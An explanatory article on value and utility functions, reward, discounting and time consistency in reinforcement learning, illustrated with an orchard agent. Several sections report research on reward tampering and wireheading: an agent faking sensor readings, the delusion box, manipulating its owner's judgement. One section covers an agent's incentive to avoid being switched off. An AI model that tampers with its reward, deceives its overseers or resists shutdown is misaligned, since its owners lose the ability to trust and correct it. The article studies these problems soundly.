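# Value functions and utility-value architectures for long-term goals in artificial agents

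## What reward, utility and value mean

An artificial agent with a long-term goal must choose actions based on results that may arrive much later, and two functions help it do so. A *utility function* defines the goal by assigning a number to how good an outcome, or a whole course of events, is. A *value function* predicts how much reward or utility to expect from the present situation onward. In chess, the utility function need only score wins, losses and draws, while the value function estimates how promising a position is on move twenty. A utility-value architecture is an agent design that includes the two functions as separate parts. The term does not refer to a single standard design, and writers use the letters U and V for different things.

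Most of these terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Utility comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty.

### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning usually models problems as Markov decision processes. The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (second edition, 2018). At each time step, the agent receives the current *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. One step later, the *environment*, which is everything outside the agent, returns a number called the *reward* and a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of taking each available action in every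 state.

The environment follows a rule, written p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state will be s′ and the reward r, given that the agent took action a in state s. Nothing earlier than s appears in the formula, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a robot's remaining battery charge affects what it can do next, the state must include that charge as well as the robot's position.

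A step need not last a fixed amount of time. An action can be a voltage applied to a motor or, in the textbook's example, a decision to go to graduate school. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent even though they are part of its body. They also place the computation of reward in the environment, even when it runs on hardware inside the robot, because the reward defines the task. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, instead opens with a diagram in which the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal.

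### Reward and return

The *reward* is the number the agent receives at one time step. For a robot in a maze, designers often set it at −1 for every step before escape, which favours quick escapes. For a robot that collects empty cans, it might be +1 per can and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto warn against using rewards to teach an agent how to achieve its goal. If a chess program earns reward for taking pieces, it may find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

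A single reward says little about a long-term goal, so the agent's objective is the *return*, the rewards from some moment on, added up. Where the task has a natural end, such as the last move of a game, a plain sum will do. Where it goes on without limit, the plain sum can be infinite, and two quite different ways of behaving may both come out at infinity. The common remedy is a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay:

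G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, this sum is always finite. For example, if the reward is 1 at every step forever, the rewards after the first form the same sum, delayed by one step and so multiplied by γ. This gives G = 1 + γG, so G = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Discounting also makes the agent prefer early rewards to late ones, though the preference can be slight. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The choice of γ matters because it can change which behaviour is best.

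### Value

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward. It depends on how the agent will behave, so a value function is always defined for a particular policy π and written V_π(s). The *action value*, Q_π(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The optimal value, V∗(s), is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q∗(s, a) is the counterpart for actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) points out that control theorists reserve the term "value function" for the optimal case, while reinforcement learning researchers use it for any policy.

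A state's value can be higher or lower than its immediate reward. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random on a small grid and receives a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving square A always gives a reward of 10, and leaving square B always gives 5. With γ at 0.9, A has a value of only 8.8, because leaving it puts the agent near the edge, where it is likely to incur penalties. B has a value of 5.3, because it leads to a better square. If the agent follows the best policy instead, the value of A rises to 24.4, even though the rewards are the same.

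The textbook's first chapter, *Introduction*, calls rewards primary and values secondary, since values are only predictions of reward. It adds that decisions are nonetheless based on values, which are much harder to determine. The environment gives the agent a reward at each step, but the agent has to estimate values and keep revising them.

What makes the estimation feasible is a relation between neighbouring states, the *Bellman equation*. In the simplest case, where nothing is left to chance, it reads

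V(s) = r + γV(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of the present state, r is the reward for the coming step, s′ is the state in which that step ends, and V(s′) is the value of being there. The factor γ appears because everything after the first step arrives one step later than it would if the agent were already in s′. Where chance plays a part, the right-hand side becomes an average:

V_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γV_π(s′))

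The part in the last brackets is the same as before. The term p(s′, r | s, a) weights each possible reward and next state by its probability, and the second sum runs over all of them. The term π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a, and the first sum runs over the actions. For the optimal value, the agent takes the best action instead of averaging over actions:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γV∗(s′))

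The infinite sum of discounted rewards can be written as a relation between the value of one state and the value of the next. An agent that knows V∗ therefore only needs to look one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it would reach, then takes the action with the largest total. This produces the best long-run behaviour because V∗ already accounts for later rewards. An agent that knows Q∗ doesn't need to look ahead, and can pick the action with the highest Q∗ value in its current state.

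According to Sutton and Barto, finding V∗ exactly requires accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and states that contain all the relevant information about the past. Backgammon meets the first and third conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. In practice, agents work with approximations.

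### The orchard

Suppose an agent looks after an orchard and chooses each season whether to tend the trees or strip them. If it *tends* them, it receives a reward of 1 and the orchard is still standing next season. If it *strips* them, selling fruit, branches and timber at once, it receives a reward of 3 and the land yields nothing after that. The orchard's two states are therefore standing and stripped, and the stripped state has value 0.

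With γ at 0.9, tending the orchard for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and stripping it is worth 3. The first figure satisfies the Bellman equation because this season's reward is 1, the orchard will still be worth 10 next season, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If someone had guessed 8, the right-hand side would have been 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and they could have seen from the mismatch of 0.2 that the guess was wrong before any harvest.

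With γ at 0.5, tending forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and stripping is worth 3, so the agent strips. The choice flips at γ = 2/3, where 1/(1 − γ) = 3. The trees, prices and rewards are the same in both cases.

Tending the orchard for a while and stripping it later is not the best plan at either discount factor. At γ = 0.9, tending for n seasons and then stripping is worth 10 − 7 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 3 for n = 0 and 3.7 for n = 1, and it keeps rising towards 10 without reaching it, so the best plan is never to strip. At γ = 0.5, the same plan is worth 2 + 0.5ⁿ, which is highest at n = 0, so the agent does best to strip at once. The orchard also shows why a value must be stated together with its policy. At γ = 0.5, tending this season has an action value of 2 if the agent will go on tending for ever, and of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 if it will strip next season. Both are below the 3 it gets by stripping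 at once.

### Utility, and the value of a whole agent

Rewards describe a goal one step at a time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), begin from the other end, with the complete course of events. They describe an agent by its *agent function* f, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. Running f in an environment E produces a particular sequence of states, the state history, which they write as effects(f, E). Their utility function U assigns a real number to every possible state history. The value of the agent is then the utility of the history it brings about:

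V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, the value is an average over the possible environments, weighted by probability. Suppose U is the discounted sum of the orchard's rewards at γ = 0.9, and there is a 20 per cent chance that blight kills the trees after one season, whatever the agent does. An agent that always tends is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and one that strips at once is still worth 3.

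Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment, as part of the definition of the designer's problem. Some agents represent it explicitly, but an agent doesn't have to. A machine with the single fixed instruction "tend" has a value of 10 in the blight-free orchard, although it has no goal and makes no predictions. It does well because its designer had already worked out what it should do, which is feasible for an orchard with two states but not for most tasks worth automating.

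Because U is defined on whole histories, it can also express things that may look like facts about the environment, such as deadlines. Russell and Subramanian place a deadline mainly in the utility function, where actions taken after a certain moment no longer add utility. Likewise, a designer who cares only whether the trees are standing in season fifty can assign a history 1 if they are and 0 if they are not, without using a discount factor.

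Their V measures how good a complete agent is, judged from outside by the whole history that results, whereas the V of reinforcement learning measures how good a state is under a given policy, and the agent can consult it while it acts. If the utility of a history is its discounted return, however, the expected utility of running a policy from the first state equals V_π of that state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this link explicit by using the discounted return of a whole trajectory of states to represent the designer's preferences, so one trajectory is better than another if its return is higher, and one gamble over trajectories is better than another if its expected return is higher. Murphy also describes maximising the expected sum of rewards as an instance of maximising expected utility.

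Not every utility function can be written as a sum of rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a running total of rewards can represent preferences over trajectories only under restrictive conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lets the discount vary between transitions and proves that rewards can then represent preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Utility is therefore the more general concept, and reward is a convenient way to write utilities that can be split into steps.

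Notation varies across this literature and is easy to misread. In *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1998), Pang and Werbos write U for the utility of a single step, which most researchers would call reward, and J for what is usually written V in reinforcement learning. They describe J as a secondary or "strategic" utility function. Below, U always means the function that defines the goal, and V means the expected return or utility from a state onward.

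### Acting now for later outcomes

J appeals to Pang and Werbos because it turns a hard problem of optimising over many time intervals into a simple one of short-term maximisation. They tested this with a neural network that takes in a picture of a maze and produces J for every square. Once J is known, a trivial local calculation gives the best direction from any square.

The difficulty is now in estimating value accurately. At γ = 0.9, the first three seasons of tending bring a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, less than the 3 from stripping. Tending exceeds stripping only with the fourth harvest, so an agent that judged by three seasons of results would strip the trees. An agent with a value function compares 3 with 1 + 0.9 × (its estimate for the standing orchard), so it will tend as long as that estimate exceeds about 2.2. The true value is 10, which leaves a wide margin for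 error. But an agent whose estimate is 2 will strip the trees and never see the harvests that would have corrected its estimate.

Some deciding outcomes take much longer than four seasons. They may come decades later, or after the agent has stopped running, so the agent cannot wait for them before it acts. Its designer must find a way to make it act now for outcomes it will not observe for a long time, if at all. How to do this depends on what the designer specifies as the goal and on where a trustworthy estimate of the outcomes can come from before they occur.

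## Stating the goal: what the utility function is about

The owner of the orchard wants living trees, but the agent observes the trees only through a sensor that reads "healthy" or "ailing". The designer must choose the utility function's input before deciding how good a living orchard is. The input could be a reward sent to the agent, the sensor's readings, the whole record of what the agent has done and observed, or the condition of the trees as the agent's world model represents it. These choices lead to the same behavior as long as the sensor works and nobody interferes with it, but to different behavior once the agent can act on the sensor.

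### Rewards and readings

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out a framework that covers all of these choices. An agent's *history* h is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, and the utility function u assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent takes the action with the highest expected sum of future utilities, each discounted for its delay. Designs differ in which parts of h u uses.

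A reinforcement learning agent uses only the reward that arrived with the latest observation. The designer doesn't have to describe a healthy orchard, because an inspector can look at the trees each season and send a 1 or a 0. The agent can therefore pursue any goal that somebody can score. The weakness is that its goal is now to receive a 1. According to Hibbard, Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that such agents will alter their environments to get reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers intended. For example, if the inspector judges from the gate, the agent could get its reward by putting up plastic trees.

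The designer could drop the inspector and define utility on the sensor's readings, for example by assigning 1 whenever the sensor reads "healthy". The function can also cover sequences of readings, such as ten healthy seasons in a row. But a sticker over the sensor that makes it read "healthy" would then satisfy the goal as well as a living tree does.

As Hibbard describes it, Dewey's alternative was to let the agent learn its utility function. The agent starts with a pool of candidates, perhaps "living trees" and "large harvests", and gives each a probability that depends on what it observes. The designer no longer has to choose the right function in advance, but the agent's observations determine its goal as well as its beliefs.

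### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a formal counterpart to the sticker, the *delusion box*, which is a function d that the agent sets as part of its action. When the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o) instead. Setting d to return "healthy" for every input is like putting a sticker on the agent's own sensor.

Their argument, which Hibbard reproduces, compares two expected rewards. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and let 1 be the highest possible reward. Using the box yields at least P. Suppose that honest work earns 0.8 on average in a world with a box. Then refusing the box yields at most 0.8P + (1 − P), where the second term generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without one. The box is certainly the better choice when

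P > 0.8P + (1 − P)

which holds once P exceeds 5/6. An agent that explores can push P close to 1 by trying the box, so it ends up inside.

Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for agents that seek a goal defined on observations and agents that seek to predict their next observation. An agent that seeks knowledge differs because its utility is higher the less probable its history was, and a box that always returns the same reading gives it no surprises. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau wrote them formally. But the arguments do not depend on how the agent makes its predictions, so predicting more accurately would not make it less inclined to use the box.

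### Whole histories

A utility function on the full history can express deadlines, promises and the order of events. It can also depend on the agent's own actions. A history in which the agent covered the sensor and then read "healthy" differs from one in which it only read "healthy", so the designer can give the first a utility of 0. But to rely on this, the designer would have to foresee every trick, including the plastic trees. The history here is the agent's own record, whereas Russell and Subramanian defined utility on the history of the world's actual states.

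*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) works out such utilities for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its environment and normally maximises reward. Some of those hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. If this is read as a chance that the agent dies at that point, the designer must assign utilities to histories that stop early. Suppose the goal is for the trees to be standing in season fifty, and someone switches the agent off in season twelve. If the unfinished history scores 0, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if the trees would thrive without it.

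In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but ends the history half the time. With weights that halve at each step, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, because an ended history gives no further reward. They consider it equally natural to treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, which leads to a different way of computing expected utility. Some goals about the infinite tail of a history have no optimal policy.

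The freedom to score any history has another drawback. A commenter in the online discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* observes that every program behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the histories the program produces and 0 to all others. Restricting utility to states of the world would rule out such functions, but the commenter rejects that too, because human values concern entire world histories. For example, people would prevent past suffering if they could.

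### Utility on the world model

Hibbard's proposal is to define utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from its actions and observations, preferring models that are short and make its history probable. It then computes utility from the model's internal states, including those it cannot observe:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, such as the health of the trees season by season. The term u_q(h, z) is the utility if z is the true history, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given everything the agent has done and observed. If u_q is 1 when the trees are alive and 0 otherwise, u(h) is the agent's probability that the trees are alive.

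Suppose blight strikes the orchard in one season out of five. A treatment saves blighted trees half the time but kills healthy ones. An agent that can see the sensor treats only when the reading is "ailing", so the trees survive with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An agent that has covered the sensor cannot tell when to treat, so its best option is to leave the trees alone, and they survive with probability 0.8. Covering the sensor therefore raises expected utility from 0.9 to 1 if utility depends on the reading, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 if utility depends on the trees.

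Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples. In the first, three hidden on-off variables run through a fixed cycle of seven patterns, with a 1 per cent chance of departing from it at each step. The agent sees two of the variables, earns utility by matching the third, and can overwrite what it sees. Overwriting its observations would hide the departures and make its guesses worse, so the agent does not overwrite them. In the second, the agent must predict a variable that can change only at every fourth step. It scores 0.875 on average if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it permanently overwrites its observations.

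These results do not contradict Ring and Orseau, whose arguments concern utilities computed from observations alone. As Hibbard says, they are also examples rather than a general proof. In them, the agent benefits from observing because the information is useful. If no treatment for blight existed, the trees would survive with probability 0.8 whether or not the agent covered the sensor, so it would have no reason to prefer either option. Hibbard similarly concedes that in a deterministic environment, an agent gains nothing by continuing to observe once it has an accurate model.

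*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) tests the idea in a different formal setting, which separates the inner state of the world from any delusion the agent has applied to itself. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, whereas one whose utility is the reward signal does best by fixing that signal at 1. Hibbard objected in private correspondence that his functions differ in spirit from these inner-state ones. The paper also finds that an agent still learning its utility function, as in Dewey's scheme, can get around this protection by shifting the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. If the owner's comments are the evidence, the orchard agent might arrange to hear only the comments that favour an easy goal.

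Hibbard's proposal therefore removes the direct incentive for self-delusion, provided that the model represents the trees and the sensor separately. This condition can be hard to meet, because if the sensor has never failed, a model with one variable for both is shorter and fits the history just as well. In Hibbard's first example, the agent learns by experiment to distinguish the environment from its observations. It overwrites its observations for a few steps, stops, and finds that the cycle has usually continued on schedule, so something other than the readings must be storing the pattern. An orchard agent that had never covered its sensor during training would lack that evidence.

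The designer must also describe "living trees" before knowing what the learned model will contain. Hibbard assumes that the utility function comes with specifications, such as text or images, which the agent matches to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, and if several things match, the goal is ambiguous. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) adds that an agent whose utility comes from human values may change the humans. If "healthy" means whatever the owner calls healthy, the agent may find it easier to persuade the owner that blighted trees are healthy than to cure the blight. He proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, so that the owner's judgement from before the persuasion still counts.

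### When a goal can be written as reward

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need the goal expressed as a number at each step. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of this number, which would mean the requirement excludes no goals. Most work on the hypothesis concerns *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state. Whether such rewards can express every goal is a separate question from delusion, since a well-formed Markov reward can still be given for a sticker.

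*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of task, it gives cases where no Markov reward induces exactly the required set or ranking.

A short case can be proved with an orchard of two fields, east and west, which the agent works in alternate seasons. In each field it can prune or graft. The owner wants the same treatment in both fields and does not mind which. Let pruning and grafting pay p and g in the east, and p′ and g′ in the west. Starting in the east, the four policies have these values:

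- Prune both: (p + γp′)/(1 − γ²)
- Graft both: (g + γg′)/(1 − γ²)
- Prune east, graft west: (p + γg′)/(1 − γ²)
- Graft east, prune west: (g + γp′)/(1 − γ²)

The values of the two uniform policies have the same sum as the values of the two mixed policies. If both uniform policies are optimal, with value v, then the values of the mixed policies sum to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both must equal v, which makes the mixed policies optimal too. No choice of rewards can therefore make the two uniform policies the only optimal ones.

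Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must act differently in the two states, and show that changing the transition rule or the discount factor does not help. A Markov reward cannot make the right action in one state depend on which of two equally good actions the agent takes in the other. For the same reason, no Markov reward can specify "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

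Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is worth more than every unacceptable one. This makes some tasks expressible. For example, rewarding pruning more than grafting expresses "anything except grafting both fields". "The same treatment in both" still can't be expressed, because each of the two acceptable policies would have to be worth more than either unacceptable one, yet the two pairs must have the same total value.

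A designer can check in advance whether any reward function expresses a particular task. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state. Requiring good policies to have higher values than bad ones therefore gives a set of linear inequalities. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that solves them in polynomial time and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of policies in environments with a handful of states. Some sets were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them, so there may be no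 suitable reward if the designer does not know which environment the agent will run in.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences between gambles over histories. The five axioms that these preferences must satisfy before a Markov reward can represent them are as follows:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
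- *Transitivity*: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third gamble C does not change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t.

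The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function u whose expected value matches the preferences. The fifth turns that utility into reward. Writing t·A for "step t, then A", it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B))

and it follows that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which has the form of the Bellman equation from the previous section.

The fifth axiom is the one that long-term goals most easily violate. Suppose the goal is that the trees are standing in season fifty, and the agent's observations do not include the date. Two histories both have standing trees in season fifty, but in one of them the trees were down in season forty-nine and the owner replanted. Both have utility 1, so the difference is 0. If one extra season is added to the start of each, the old season forty-nine becomes season fifty, and one history has utility 1 while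 the other has utility 0. No factor γ(t) can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. The problem disappears if the observations include the date, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for standing trees on that date.

Other long-term goals can be expressed with a reward and a discount, even when they concern the entire future. For "Never let the trees die", a designer can set r = −1 and γ = 0 for a step in which the trees are dead, and r = 0 and γ = 1 for every other step. A history is then worth −1 if the trees ever die and 0 if they don't. This works because the theorem allows the discount to vary. The goal of treating both fields alike still can't be expressed, because pruning the west is better after pruning the east and worse after grafting the east, and a non-negative discount factor can't reverse a preference.

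Limits on risk break independence and continuity instead. Suppose the owner wants the highest income from plans with at most a 10 per cent chance of losing the trees. Plan A earns 5 with a 10 per cent risk, and plan B earns 8 with a 20 per cent risk, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides between each plan and a riskless plan C that earns 1. The mixture with A earns 3 on average, and the mixture with B earns 4.5 with a 10 per cent risk. Both are within the limit, so the owner prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Continuity fails because the owner prefers A to C, but adding any chance of B to A breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than C, so no mixture of A and B is as good as C. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes the same point with a different example. Limits of this kind are common in engineering, so whether these violations count against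 the owner or against the axioms is a matter of judgement.

### Several aims, caution and open options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that designers often have, and require the reward to rank all policies correctly. A weaker standard would only require it to make one chosen policy optimal, and a Markov reward can always do this if that policy picks a fixed action in each state. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

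Their first theorem concerns agents with several rewards, such as income and wildlife. A single reward can replace them only if the designer's ranking amounts to maximising a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express "the survival of the trees first, income only to break ties". Nor can it express "make the worse of the two scores as high as possible", because the right choice between a unit of income and a unit of wildlife can then depend on how much of each the agent already has, and a Markov reward does not depend on that. A designer can express more by keeping several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of rewards. In the two-field orchard, one reward could be 1 for pruning the east and −1/γ for pruning the west, with the values swapped in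 the other. Only the uniform policies keep both returns at zero or above.

Skalse and Abate next consider risk-averse preferences, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this with a utility that rises ever more slowly as the return grows, such as its logarithm. They prove that when γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking but doesn't fit this form, so no Markov reward has the logarithm of the original return as its own return. One may still exist for a particular environment, such as one that branches like a tree, so that each state reveals the whole path to it. But the designer would have to know that environment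 in detail, and the reward might fail in another.

The last class is *modal* goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, "always be able to replant" requires only that replanting stay possible. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can replant and reward it for staying among them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible. This is a serious gap for an agent meant to run for decades in changing conditions, because its owner often cares most about keeping options open.

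### Adding memory

Many of these failures occur because the state omits something about the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that, given only the first four axioms, the designer can define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility, r = u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is the history h followed by step t. This requires the agent or its designer to remember the entire history, which soon becomes impractical.

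A *reward machine* records only the part of the past that affects the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small set of memory states, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur and for what reward to give in each. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 in the second state and 0 in the first, and breaking a decoration ends the task without reward. Ordinary learning algorithms apply because the reward is Markov in the pair of robot position and machine state, though not in position alone.

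The two-field orchard needs a machine that records whether the agent last pruned or grafted, and gives a reward of 1 for repeating the treatment. Always pruning and always grafting then receive the same reward, and switching every season receives none. For the season-fifty goal, the machine counts the seasons using fifty states.

Adding memory makes learning harder because the agent must estimate a value for each combination of environment state and machine state. The calendar turns two orchard states into a hundred, and ten independent yes-or-no facts about the past would multiply the number of states by 1,024. Toro Icarte and colleagues partly offset this difficulty by showing the machine to the agent, which can then break the task into stages and learn from fewer trials. Their machines are finite, however, and cannot keep an unlimited count, so they cannot express "Plant at least as many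 trees as you have ever felled" unless the designer sets a maximum. An ordinary machine also cannot represent noisy rewards, because it outputs fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) removes this restriction.

A reward machine also needs a *labelling function* to signal events, such as the robot getting coffee or a tree dying. Methods that learn reward machines from data usually need these labels in advance. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) instead learn the triggers from data, and test the method in two small simulated worlds. In the orchard, the label "tree alive" would probably come from the sensor, so a sticker would cause errors in the reward machine just as it does in a reward based on the reading.

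The goal of always being able to replant requires a world model. More memory is not enough, because two agents can have identical histories in environments with different rules, and replanting may be possible in only one of those environments. The modal reward functions that Skalse and Abate define therefore take the environment's transition rule as an input. The designer then depends on the agent's model being right about soil, seed and climate, and must also decide what happens to the goal when that model changes.

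## Setting the discount rate and the horizon

After choosing what the utility function is about, the designer must decide how much delay should count against an outcome. In most learning agents, a single number, the discount factor γ, sets this. It also keeps infinite sums finite and makes learning more stable, but the value that helps learning may not fit the goal.

### Two jobs for one number

When γ is part of the goal, it sets how much later rewards are worth relative to rewards now. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention two justifications for a constant rate. It can represent a fixed rate of interest, or an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. If blight has a 10 per cent chance of killing an agent's orchard each season, γ = 0.9 reasonably represents that risk. But if the agent's world model already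 includes the blight, using the same γ counts the risk twice.

The discount factor γ also affects how fast an agent learns, which is separate from what the owner wants. When an agent improves its estimates by repeatedly replacing V(s) with r + γV(s′), any error in V(s′) carries into the new estimate multiplied by γ. Errors halve in about seven rounds at γ = 0.9, but take about 700 at γ = 0.999. An engineer whose agent learns too slowly therefore has a reason to lower γ.

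Lowering the discount factor γ changes the goal. A reward of 1,000 due in 1,000 steps has a present value of 1,000 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.04 at γ = 0.99 and about 368 at γ = 0.999. Offered a reward of 1 now instead, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes it, while an agent with γ = 0.999 waits. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.993, so a small adjustment made to help training can determine whether the agent pursues the distant reward.

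The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Rewards within the effective horizon carry about 63 per cent of the total weight, and rewards ten horizons away carry almost none. Small changes in γ matter most when γ is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that going from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of an endless stream of constant rewards by more than 10 per cent.

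The right γ also depends on the length of a step. If the orchard agent acts daily instead of once per 90-day season, a γ of 0.9 per season must become 0.9^(1/90), or about 0.9988 per day. A designer who leaves γ at 0.9 gives the agent an effective horizon of ten days instead of ten seasons.

A designer can keep the two roles of γ separate by fixing one γ as part of the goal and treating any lower value used in training as an approximation. The designer then evaluates the trained policy under the goal's γ. An orchard agent trained at γ = 0.5 strips the trees, so it fails this test if the goal's γ is 0.9. If the owner does not want to discount at all, the designer can compare policies by their average reward per step.

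### Plans that change with time

An agent is *time consistent* if it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. It can still respond to new information, because a full plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. In Lattimore and Hutter's definition, the policy that is best under the agent's discount weights today must prescribe the same action after every history as the policy that is best under its discount weights at any later time.

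*Hyperbolic discounting*, which economists often use to describe human behaviour, fails this test. In its simplest form, it gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay). Suppose an agent can have 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12:

| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/13 = 1.15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 |

The agent plans to wait for the 15, becomes indifferent on day 7, and takes the 10 on day 10, although it has learned nothing new. People make similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights also fail to keep sums finite, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

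With a constant γ, the later reward is worth 1.5γ² times the earlier one on every day up to day 10. The agent therefore waits if γ is above about 0.82 and otherwise never plans to.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, an agent's preferences stay consistent over time only if it discounts at a constant rate. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n days away. Today, the agent gives a reward tomorrow the weight w(1) and a reward the day after w(2). Tomorrow, it will give the same two rewards the weights w(0) and w(1). Its preferences between them stay the same only if w(2)/w(1) = w(1)/w(0). The same argument applied to later days shows that each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor, γ.

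Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose weights also depend on their age. They write d_t^k for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t, and prove that the scheme is consistent if and only if

d_t^k = α_k d_t^1 for all t ≥ k

where α_k is a constant that may change with age but does not depend on t. In other words, the agent must always use the weights it started with, apart from a common factor that does not affect its choices. A designer can therefore assign almost any weights to calendar dates, as long as the agent keeps to them.

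Under one such scheme, a fixed lifetime, the agent gives equal weight to every season up to the fiftieth and none to later seasons. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime to avoid infinite sums and inconsistency. However, the designer must know the lifetime in advance, and an orchard agent with this goal would strip the trees in season fifty.

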